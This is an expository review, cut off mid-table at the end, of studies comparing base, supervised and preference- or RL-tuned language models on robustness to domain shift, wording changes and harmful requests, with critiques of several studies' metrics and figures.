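Some of the figures also look wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of MedCalc's seven categories, although they differ by 30 points on GSM8K. Both models' scores also fall by more than 15 points when the prompt includes a worked example, while the other six base models improve. At least one of the two rows is probably a mistake, and the two rows account for the largest differences in the table. Without these two pairs, the base version leads in four of the remaining six.

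The results also depended on the grading program. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one grader and 0.8 points higher with another. For Kimi-K2, switching between the two graders changed which version scored higher. Some grading errors came from differences in notation, such as two ways of typesetting the same fraction.

The study shows that a base model can match or beat its tuned version when a developer samples varied attempts and has a way to recognize a correct one. It gives little evidence about how the two models compare when a doctor asks once and reads one answer.

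In another test of specialized knowledge, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and tuned models on 94 tasks about real-world statistics. In every model family, the tuned version did as well as the base version or better overall, although tuning lowered the score on a few tasks for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. On several tasks, the base model scored zero and the tuned version scored higher. In those cases, the base model may have had the knowledge but failed to answer in a usable form.

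### Reasoning off the preferred path

The clearest evidence that tuning makes models more robust comes from a test that restricts a model's wording without changing the subject. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked the words that models were most likely to use next. Whenever a model's most probable next token would start a new word, the software set that token's probability to zero, so the model used the second most probable token instead. A model about to write "total" might have to write "sum". Harsher versions blocked the top two, four or eight tokens. The software didn't block tokens in the middle of a word, because doing so mostly produces broken spelling.

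The researchers measured retention, the share of problems a model solved normally that it could still solve with its first choices blocked. Both versions of each model got the same prompts and the same decoding, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one on MedCalc. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
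| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 93% |

Tuning made a large difference for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. That model often failed by repeating a fragment until it reached the token limit, and raising the limit left its retention about the same. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did benefit. Tuning raised its accuracy with blocked tokens from 36 to 75 percent of its normal accuracy, though this is a slightly different measure from retention and was tested on only 100 problems.

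The tuned models also faced a stronger disturbance in the three families that improved. Kamijo and colleagues measured it in bits:

disturbance = log₂(probability of the blocked token / probability of the token used instead)

If a model's first choice has a probability of 0.8 and its replacement has a probability of 0.1, the disturbance is log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. Tuned models usually put more probability on their first choice, so replacing it moved them further from what they would have written, but they still solved more of the problems than untuned models did.

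Tuning made little difference on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. It could not help with programming either, because required words such as "return" have no synonyms, so nearly every program failed.

The only unfamiliar material in this experiment is the model's own partly written solution. The question, its subject and the correct answer stay the same. Of the five kinds of shift, this is closest to a new setting. The results don't contradict those on MedCalc, because a model might recover from an awkward phrase and still not know how to calculate a safe dose for a patient with kidney disease. These results may also partly reflect training on similar material, since developers often include worked math solutions in their tuning data.

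### New wordings of the same request

Early instruction-tuned models were sensitive to wording even when they could do the task. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for more than 70 tasks. They then tested versions of Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca (an early assistant built on LLaMA) on both the new instructions and instructions from the models' tuning data.

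The new wordings lowered average scores by 2.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. The loss was much larger on some tasks. For example, Alpaca-7B's accuracy at sorting texts into several categories fell from 32.1 to 16.4 percent. Most models lost less than a point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the students' instructions were similar to the ones in the tuning data. Larger versions of Flan-T5, up to 11 billion parameters, were no less sensitive to the new wordings than small ones.

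Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction still specified the right form of answer, such as a choice between categories, and the model could apparently infer much of the rest of the task from the example.

Sun and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether the base models were better or worse. Two later comparisons led to different conclusions.

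Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and found that tuned versions were less sensitive than base versions. They made trivial changes to multiple-choice prompts, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Instead of checking only whether the answer changed, they calculated how much each combination of words contributed to the model's score for the correct answer. If a contribution is I with one prompt and I′ with the other, its instability is

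|I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|) / 2]

A contribution that moves from 0.62 to 0.61 has an instability of 0.02, while one that moves from 0.52 to −0.06 has the maximum instability of 2 because its sign has changed. Most of the important contributions were unstable even when the final answer stayed the same, so this measure detects changes that a user would never see. A lower value is a good sign, but a developer can't tell from it how many answers will change.

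Chatterjee and colleagues, however, found that ordinary instruction tuning often made models more sensitive to misspellings, rewordings and changes of format. For Llama-3-8B, this happened with all three tuning datasets. Their index uses open-ended prompts instead of multiple-choice questions. They also tuned base models on one dataset at a time, while the tuned models in the larger study were mostly finished assistants with longer and more varied training. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

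### Training on varied and noisy instructions

If a model relies too much on familiar wording, tuning it on more varied wording might help. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase some of the tuning instructions. They then added a few vectors in front of each prompt and trained only those, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's outputs for an instruction and for its paraphrase. This raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy with new wordings from 42.9 to 46.6 percent on a varied set of reasoning tasks. Training all the weights on the same paraphrases lowered accuracy, so adding paraphrases was not enough on its own. According to *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), a later method called PAFT varies the prompt throughout fine-tuning so that the model depends less on any one version.

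In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models on about 123,000 examples. In some versions of the data, they deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words in the instructions, or added spelling mistakes, but left the responses unchanged. For example, "Translate the sentence into French" could become "Translate sentence French".

The table compares each untuned model with a version tuned on clean instructions and one tuned entirely on damaged instructions. BIG-Bench Hard tests reasoning.

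| Model and test | Test instructions | Untuned | Tuned on clean | Tuned on damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, MMLU | Clean | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| | Damaged | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 72B, BIG-Bench Hard | Clean | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| | Damaged | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | Clean | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| | Damaged | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |

Ordinary tuning and tuning on damaged instructions both improved the two large models' scores on damaged instructions. For the small Qwen model, ordinary tuning increased the drop on damaged instructions from 11.8 to 16.2 points, and tuning on damaged instructions undid most of that increase. But noise in the tuning data rarely raised or lowered a score by more than a point or two. Adding noise is easy to try because it requires no new responses, but the improvement is small and doesn't solve sensitivity to wording in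 general.

The same study's results on school math are hard to believe. The untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9 percent with clean instructions, 12.5 percent with a quarter of them damaged, and 42.7 percent with all of them damaged. More damage should not raise the score that much, so a problem in the prompts or the grading is more likely than a real effect.

### Getting an easy question right every time

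Current assistants answer most simple questions correctly but can still fail when someone asks again or changes a detail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layout or other details but require the same skill. Some variants have a different answer from the original, so they are not just rewordings.

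The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. The estimates for the same five models averaged 86 percent and ranged from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some decline is inevitable when a test requires 16 successes. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The real models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time, and the rest from questions it missed only sometimes.

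When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on every try. The model therefore seems to have the skill but lose it under particular conditions. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise. Wording explains only part of the problem, since about 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and the models were more consistent on text.

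All 18 models are released products, and Kelly and colleagues did not compare them with their base versions. Their results show that post-training has not eliminated this kind of inconsistency, but not whether it reduced or increased it. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower.

### Practice with the format of the test

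A tuned model may do better on a new subject only because it has practiced the test's format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from leakage, in which the test questions end up in the training data. A model trained on thousands of other four-choice questions has learned to pick a letter, which helps on a four-choice medical test even if the model has learned no medicine.

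The researchers divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report using instruction data in pretraining. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or about 600,000 math problems, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test. They found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, where the newer models had led by about 6 and 15 points before this fine-tuning.

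To separate the effect of the question format from that of memorized answers, the researchers used two tests that normally don't list the options. The model's answer is the option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models scored about the same this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Memorized answers would have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice.

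This can make comparisons of base and tuned models overstate or understate the benefit of tuning. A tuned model that scores higher on legal questions may have learned only how to reply in the required form. But a base model may also have practiced replying in that form during pretraining. Qwen 1.5's developers, for example, included instruction data in its pretraining, which would make later tuning appear less useful than it was.

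Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task practice before comparing them. For clinical calculations, a researcher could tune the base and instruction-tuned versions on the same practice problems, use the same sampling method for both, and test them on types of calculation absent from the practice set. If the instruction-tuned version still did better, familiarity with the format would be an unlikely explanation. A hospital that plans to use a model as released should also look at the unadjusted scores, because its staff will benefit from the model's skill with formats regardless of how the model acquired it.

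## Does preference tuning hold up better than supervised tuning on new domains?

Preference-tuned models usually score higher than supervised ones on a new domain. But they also tend to score higher on familiar inputs, and their scores often fall as much or more when the domain changes. The answer therefore depends on whether we measure the score on the new domain or the drop from the familiar one. In one comparison of six methods, the training data mattered more than the method.

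### RLHF on news and multi-step instructions

Kirk and colleagues provide the best-known comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA on about 117,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They also tried best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Best-of-16 and RLHF used the same reward model, so comparing them helps separate the value of the reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning.

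The instruction-following experiments tested models from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for learning from feedback. One set of test instructions came from the same process as the training data, and two others were chosen to differ from it. AlpacaEval collects requests from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, generated for the study, contains requests with several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining each choice. GPT-4 compared every response with a reference.

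| Shift | Ranking on the shifted test | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Familiar instructions to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Familiar instructions to Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test set, familiar or not, but on two of the three shifts its score fell by about as much as SFT's. The paper's abstract states that RLHF generalizes better than SFT, particularly under larger shifts, while its discussion calls the results "mixed" after controlling for in-distribution scores. The absolute scores support the abstract's claim, but the drops in score support it only on Sequential Instructions. Head-to-head comparisons add a little support, since RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval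 than on familiar instructions.

Sequential Instructions may not be the largest shift from the training data. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured how similar the average prompt in each test set was to the average training prompt. The similarity was 0.13 for the familiar test instructions, 0.08 for AlpacaEval and 0.15 for Sequential Instructions. So although the multi-step requests are harder than the training data, their subjects are no less familiar. RLHF may have helped the model complete demanding requests without making it any better at new subjects. The RLHF models also tended to write longer responses, which could have helped by leaving more room to cover every step.

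RLHF's higher score on news is somewhat uncertain, because a small human check did not confirm it. Kirk and colleagues had two people per item check GPT-4's judgments on 25 inputs from each summarization test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24 percent of the time and the SFT summary 8 percent of the time, while the human raters preferred each to the reference 30 percent of the time. GPT-4's difference is only four articles, so this sample is too small to overturn the result. On larger sets of existing human comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 71.7 percent of the time for Reddit and 65.5 percent for news, about as often as people agreed with one another.

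The researchers repeated the summarization experiment with five models from OPT, an older open family, at sizes up to 6.7 billion parameters. They divided the Reddit data by post length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. At the largest size, best-of-N again did best and SFT worst. However, the scores came from another reward model trained on the same collection of human comparisons. That probably favors RLHF and best-of-N, since both select for outputs that such a model scores highly.

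RLHF also made a model's summaries of the same post much more alike. For the largest OPT model, a measure of how much the summaries differed in meaning fell from 0.45 after SFT to 0.06 after RLHF. Kirk and colleagues tried to restore variety in the LLaMA model by raising the KL penalty, testing values from 0.01 to 1.0, but higher penalties reduced variety further and generally lowered the win rate. This is odd, because a strong enough penalty would keep the model close to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result.

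### Six methods trained on Reddit alone

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, extended the comparison to SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and tested three shifts: from Reddit summaries to news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from harmful requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. For the first two shifts, GPT-5-nano compared each response with one written by a person.

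The table shows Llama's win rates on summaries when all the tuning data came from Reddit. PPO, GRPO and DPO each started from the SFT model.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that methods using a fixed set of preferences, such as DPO, specialize too much in the source domain, while GRPO is less prone to this. The gap was 25.7 points for ORPO and 38.0 for KTO without prior SFT. The researchers suggest that DPO keeps reinforcing the differences within the same Reddit pairs, whereas GRPO trains on new responses as the model changes.

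In absolute terms, however, DPO, PPO and GRPO all scored between 58 and 60 on news, more than 20 points above SFT. DPO's gap is large because DPO did so much better on Reddit, and a developer who chose it would have lost almost nothing on news. PPO's gap is negative because PPO lowered the Reddit score from 59.6 to 44.3, so it isn't a sign of robustness. The researchers attribute this drop partly to forgetting caused by unstable training.

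Llama's results support preference tuning, but OLMo's hardly do. When tuned only on Reddit data, OLMo scored 42.8 on news with GRPO, 41.7 with PPO and 39.0 with SFT. It scored 39.1 without tuning.

### Adding examples from the new domain

Developers often have plenty of text from a new domain but no preference judgments about it. Karouzos and colleagues tested two ways to use such text. One was to include the existing news summaries in SFT. The other was pseudo-labeling, which used a larger model to create preference pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three summaries of each article, and the researchers labeled each one as better than the summary that came with the article. They then used the larger model's summaries for SFT and the pairs for DPO.

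They also had the larger model, or teacher, write summaries of Reddit posts, to separate the benefit of using a teacher from the benefit of using news data. These are Llama's win rates.

| Method and data | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| SFT, teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.4 | 44.2 |
| SFT, teacher's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 |
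| DPO, Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| DPO, teacher's Reddit summaries | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| DPO, teacher's news summaries | 95.8 | 78.5 |

Adding ordinary news summaries to SFT raised its news score to 57.3, about what DPO scored without any news data. With the teacher's news summaries, SFT did better than DPO. The amount of data mattered little, since SFT scored 83.7 with a tenth of the teacher's summaries.

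Preference tuning on one domain can improve performance on another, even after SFT on both. OLMo scored 40.4 on news after SFT on Reddit and news, and 66.9 after further DPO on preferences about Reddit summaries.

Training order also affected the results. Llama scored 56.4 on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2 after SFT in the reverse order. The researchers suggest that late training on news made the model forget how to summarize. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Llama's score of 54.9 after SFT on news alone, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

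The Reddit scores don't fit Karouzos and colleagues' explanation that most of the benefit of pseudo-labeling comes from training on the right domain. They base it on the news scores, which the teacher's news summaries raised far more than its Reddit summaries did. But on Reddit, the SFT model trained on the teacher's news summaries scored 95.7, while the one trained on its Reddit summaries scored only 72.4. If matching the test domain were the main cause, the second model should have scored higher. Something else about the news summaries, such as their length or style, probably raised the judge's scores on both test sets.

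### What the judge and the teacher reward

The test also closely resembles the training. Pseudo-labeling trains the student to treat the teacher's summary as better than the original, and the win rate measures how often the judge prefers the student's summary to an original. In a sample of news summaries, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's to the originals 96.5 percent of the time. A student could therefore reach a very high win rate just by copying the teacher's style. Readers may want that style, but the study's human raters checked only the engineering and cooking questions, not the news summaries. They agreed with the judge 62 to 80 percent of the time.

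The students' outputs became very similar. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning.

| Method | Reddit data only | Teacher's news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

SFT lost as much variety as DPO when both learned from the teacher, so the teacher's data must be the main cause. PPO and GRPO kept more variety because they trained partly on their own responses, though PPO had the least variety of the six methods with Reddit data alone.

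Some similarity among sixteen summaries of one article is expected, but summaries of unrelated articles also became alike, which is a more serious problem. After DPO on the teacher's data, the students' summaries of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and football all began with "The article discusses", followed by what the author argues or describes. About 10 percent of the students' summaries followed this template, close to the teacher's 10.5 percent. The share was about 0.2 percent for models trained on Reddit and for the original summaries. The judge compares one summary at a time with its reference, so it can't penalize this repetition.

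A judge can also overlook a response that suits the wrong domain. Models trained on engineering questions did about as well on cooking questions as on engineering ones, which suggests that the shift hardly mattered. But when a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model's answer covered smoke, flare-ups and oven fires. Karouzos and colleagues then told the judge to prefer a professional cook's manner and penalize engineering jargon.

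| Llama's training | Ordinary judge | Judge told to consider cooking style |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, engineering | 60.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, engineering | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| SFT, teacher's cooking answers | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| DPO, teacher's cooking answers | 75.5 | 79.0 |

The new instructions explicitly told the judge to penalize the style of the engineering-trained models, but lowered their scores by only 3 to 4 points, so most of their helpfulness seems to have carried over. DPO had almost no advantage over SFT under either judge, so preference tuning may matter less on a near shift like this one than on the shift from Reddit to news.

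For harmful requests, the score is the share of responses that an OpenAI moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. The base Llama model scored 38.4 percent on cybercrime and 32.9 percent on violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences raised these scores only to 43.9 and 39.5 percent. The small gap between the two domains is not evidence of robustness, because the training had barely worked even on cybercrime. With the teacher's responses to violent requests, GRPO reached 99.8 and 95.6 percent. But a model that refused every request would score 100 percent, and the test didn't include harmless requests that might reveal excessive refusals.

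The choice of preference-tuning method could also undo the gains from training on the teacher's responses. SFT on those responses brought OLMo to 95.6 percent on violence, but adding DPO on the same data lowered it to 63.1 percent. KTO and ORPO kept OLMo above 95 percent.

### Accuracy, brevity and safety under shift

A win rate combines many qualities in one number. Janiak and colleagues measured five of them separately: accuracy, safety, conciseness, variety, and whether a model that refuses a harmful request offers a safe alternative. They started from AlpacaFarm's SFT version of LLaMA-7B and applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, using a mix of ordinary and safety-related preferences.

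Llama-3.1-70B judged the responses. In the table, "accurate" is the share of responses at least as accurate as the reference, and "harmful" is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are collections of harmful requests not used for training.

| Method | Accurate: familiar | Accurate: AlpacaEval | Accurate: multi-step | Harmful: familiar | Harmful: BeaverTails | Harmful: DataAdvisor |
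|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6% | 62.6% | 82.9% | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

On the multi-step instructions, DPO and KTO were about 10 points more accurate than SFT, but PPO was no more accurate than SFT. Kirk and colleagues had found RLHF's clearest advantage on this test, but GPT-4 judged overall quality in their study, so that advantage may have been in something other than accuracy. The later PPO model was also trained on safety data and had a higher KL penalty than theirs.

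DPO was accurate, but its responses were much longer. On the multi-step instructions, the judge rated only 29.6 percent of DPO's responses at least as concise as the reference, compared with 58.0 percent for SFT and 55.0 percent for PPO. Conciseness is the least reliable of these measures, since human raters agreed with the judge on it only 63 percent of the time, versus 98 percent for safety.

The safety comparison is unfair to SFT because the SFT model was not trained on the safety data. The four preference methods all used the same data, so they are easier to compare. Their models fulfilled between 1.5 and 8.5 percent of familiar harmful requests, but between 2.0 and 45.8 percent of those in DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only familiar requests would have missed most of the difference between the methods.

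But the order of KTO and DPO reversed when the researchers started with Qwen2 instead of LLaMA. With Qwen2, KTO fulfilled 15.8 percent of the DataAdvisor requests and DPO fulfilled 42.1 percent. One study of one base model is therefore not enough to choose between preference methods for a new domain.

### Whether the reward model is the weak link

RLHF could fail on a new domain because the reward model misjudges responses there or because the language model writes worse ones. Kirk and colleagues found little sign that their reward model was the cause. Its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 75.8 percent on Reddit summaries to 71.6 percent on news summaries, but agreement between people was also about 4 points lower on news, so the news comparisons were probably just harder to judge.

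The best-of-16 results support this. Best-of-16 depends on both the SFT model, which writes the candidates, and the reward model, which can only choose among them. If both had become worse on news, their combined losses should have given best-of-16 a larger gap than SFT. The two gaps were the same, which suggests that the decline came from the SFT model.

Other reward models have been less reliable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that current reward models generalize poorly, especially those that only output a score. In one experiment it describes, a reward model had 72.3 percent accuracy on familiar prompts and responses. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered this to 70.3 percent, and replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it to 65.7 percent.

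So unfamiliar responses did more damage than unfamiliar prompts. This matters especially for reinforcement learning, which moves the model's responses away from those the reward model learned to judge. But a random word is a crude change, and a tuned model's new responses will usually differ in subtler ways.

DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer can use the log-ratios in its loss as an implicit one. According to the survey, the accuracy of these implicit reward models fell by up to 7 percent on responses from a different model, and separate reward models did better. This might help explain a large drop for DPO on a new domain, but the tests measured how well the models ranked responses, not how well they wrote them.

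The safety results from Janiak and colleagues suggest that it matters a great deal when a system uses the reward model. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, but on DataAdvisor PPO fulfilled 2.0 percent of harmful requests and best-of-16 fulfilled 73.9 percent. PPO uses the reward model only during training, on familiar prompts, and the tuned model can then apply what it has learned to new ones. Best-of-16 uses the reward model to choose among 16 responses to each new prompt, so it works only if at least one response is safe and the reward model picks a safe one.

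The SFT model fulfilled 91.3 percent of these requests. If every response had the same independent 91.3 percent chance of being harmful, all 16 candidates would be harmful about 23 percent of the time (0.913¹⁶). Best-of-16 produced harmful responses much more often than that. Either the SFT model complied almost every time with certain requests, leaving no safe candidate, or the reward model often scored a harmful response above a safe one. The published results don't separate these explanations, but a researcher could do so by checking how often the 16 candidates include a safe response and how often the reward model selects it.

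### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust preference tuning tries to prepare a model for a shift before it happens. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over its preference pairs, so the model may do badly if most of its users have tastes that were rare in the data. The robust version considers a whole set U of possible populations and minimizes the loss on the worst of them:

minimize over θ: the largest average DPO loss on pairs drawn from Q, for any Q in U

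Here θ is the model's weights and Q is one possible distribution of preference pairs. The set U contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, so a developer must decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for.

If KL divergence measures the distance, the worst Q contains the same pairs as the training data but gives more weight to high-loss pairs. It multiplies each pair's weight by e^(η × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number η is larger when U allows a larger shift.

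Suppose 80 percent of the pairs come from people who like short answers, with an average loss of 0.4, and 20 percent from people who like long ones, with an average loss of 1.2. The ordinary average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.56. For simplicity, let every pair in a group have that group's average loss. With η = 1, the weights become

short: 0.8 × e^0.4 = 1.19, or 64 percent after rescaling

long: 0.2 × e^1.2 = 0.66, or 36 percent after rescaling

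The worst-case loss is now about 0.69, and training pays nearly twice as much attention to the smaller group as before.

Reweighting can't represent people who contributed no pairs. An alternative measure, the Wasserstein distance, lets Q contain new examples close to the existing ones, with a penalty for each change. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this penalty may not match what people consider similar, and that excessive caution can lower average performance. The method may also give extra weight to labeling mistakes, because a pair with its labels reversed will often have a high loss.

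*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced two robust versions of DPO, one using KL divergence and the other Wasserstein distance. The paper reports that ordinary DPO does worse when evaluation preferences differ from training preferences, and that both robust versions consistently do better across several alignment tasks.

Robust preference tuning can require more data. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) replaces DPO's loss with one that trains the model to match the difference in reward between two responses. Earlier analyses of robust DPO guaranteed that the squared error in the parameters would shrink in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. Sahu and Wells prove a rate of d/n, so halving the squared error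 takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The proof assumes linear rewards and a very simple form of model, so it does not directly cover a large language model. In their experiments, the method beat both robust and ordinary baselines on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training.

*TPO* (2026) divides domain shift into changes in the groups of people, their prompts and their preferences, and models all three together. It reports results that are "superior or competitive" compared with ordinary and robust DPO, so the added complexity may bring no improvement in some cases.

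*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the same idea within a single response, giving more weight to the parts with a high training loss. Compared with the same training without the robust objective, this improved Llama3-8B's accuracy on a set of competition math problems by 4.4 points and raised Qwen3-8B's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.8 to 40.5 percent. But SFT alone also scored 40.5 percent on LiveCodeBench, so the robust objective only recovered what preference tuning had lost on that test. Training with the robust objective took about 17 percent longer.

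## Does reinforcement learning generalize where supervised tuning only memorizes?

Models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) usually perform better under new rules and on new kinds of task than models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same problems. But the size of this advantage depends heavily on the SFT data. In some experiments, SFT matched RL when its data included varied prompts, worked reasoning or many solutions to each problem, although the best of those data came from models that had already been trained with RL.

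### A card game with a new rule

The best-known evidence comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained the text-and-image model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to play a card game. The model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt states the rule each time.

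With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the training rule gives 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24. Under the new rule, the king counts as 13 and the same sum comes to 27, so a correct answer is 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 = 24. A model that takes the card values from the prompt can find this equation, while one that has learned to treat every king as a 10 will keep giving the old one.

In another task, the model navigated city streets by following directions. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and turns such as "slightly right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

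Every run began with some SFT. From that shared checkpoint, Chu and colleagues continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. For RL they used PPO, with a program that checked each answer and let the model revise it. The table shows accuracy under the new rule.

| Task | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
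| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures give accuracy per move, not per route. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8 percent of moves right would complete a ten-move route without a mistake only a little over 40 percent of the time.

In all four rows, SFT lowered accuracy by more than RL raised it. In the text card game, the drop from SFT makes up 8.1 points of the 11.6-point accuracy gap between the two final models, and the RL model still fails on 85 percent of hands. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that narrow SFT hurts performance under a new rule than that RL teaches a general skill.

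RL gained more when only the appearance of the task changed. RL training on black suits raised accuracy on red suits from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 percent. RL training on routes in New York raised the score on routes in other cities from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, while SFT lowered it to 11.1 percent.

These gains depended on the setup. With one verification step per problem, RL improved accuracy under the new card rule by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten steps. RL without any SFT failed completely, because the base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer. RL also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT. In these experiments, RL was therefore an alternative to further SFT, but it still needed some SFT first.

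### From math to other subjects

A change in the value of a king is a small, artificial shift. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on math helps or hurts elsewhere. They compared more than 20 open reasoning models with their base models, using a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on math)

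If a model's math scores rise by 50 percent and its other scores by 10 percent, the index is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell. RL models consistently had higher indexes than SFT models, whose indexes were often negative on tasks that need little reasoning.

The index can be misleading because dividing by a small gain in math produces a very large number. One SFT model that the researchers trained themselves improved only slightly at math but got an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks. Their RL model got 79.6, although its average score on those tasks was higher. The 20 models also came from different developers and differed in data as well as method.

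A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems in two ways. In SFT, the model learned to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. In RL, it generated its own solutions and received a reward for each correct answer.

| Tests | Base | SFT | RL |
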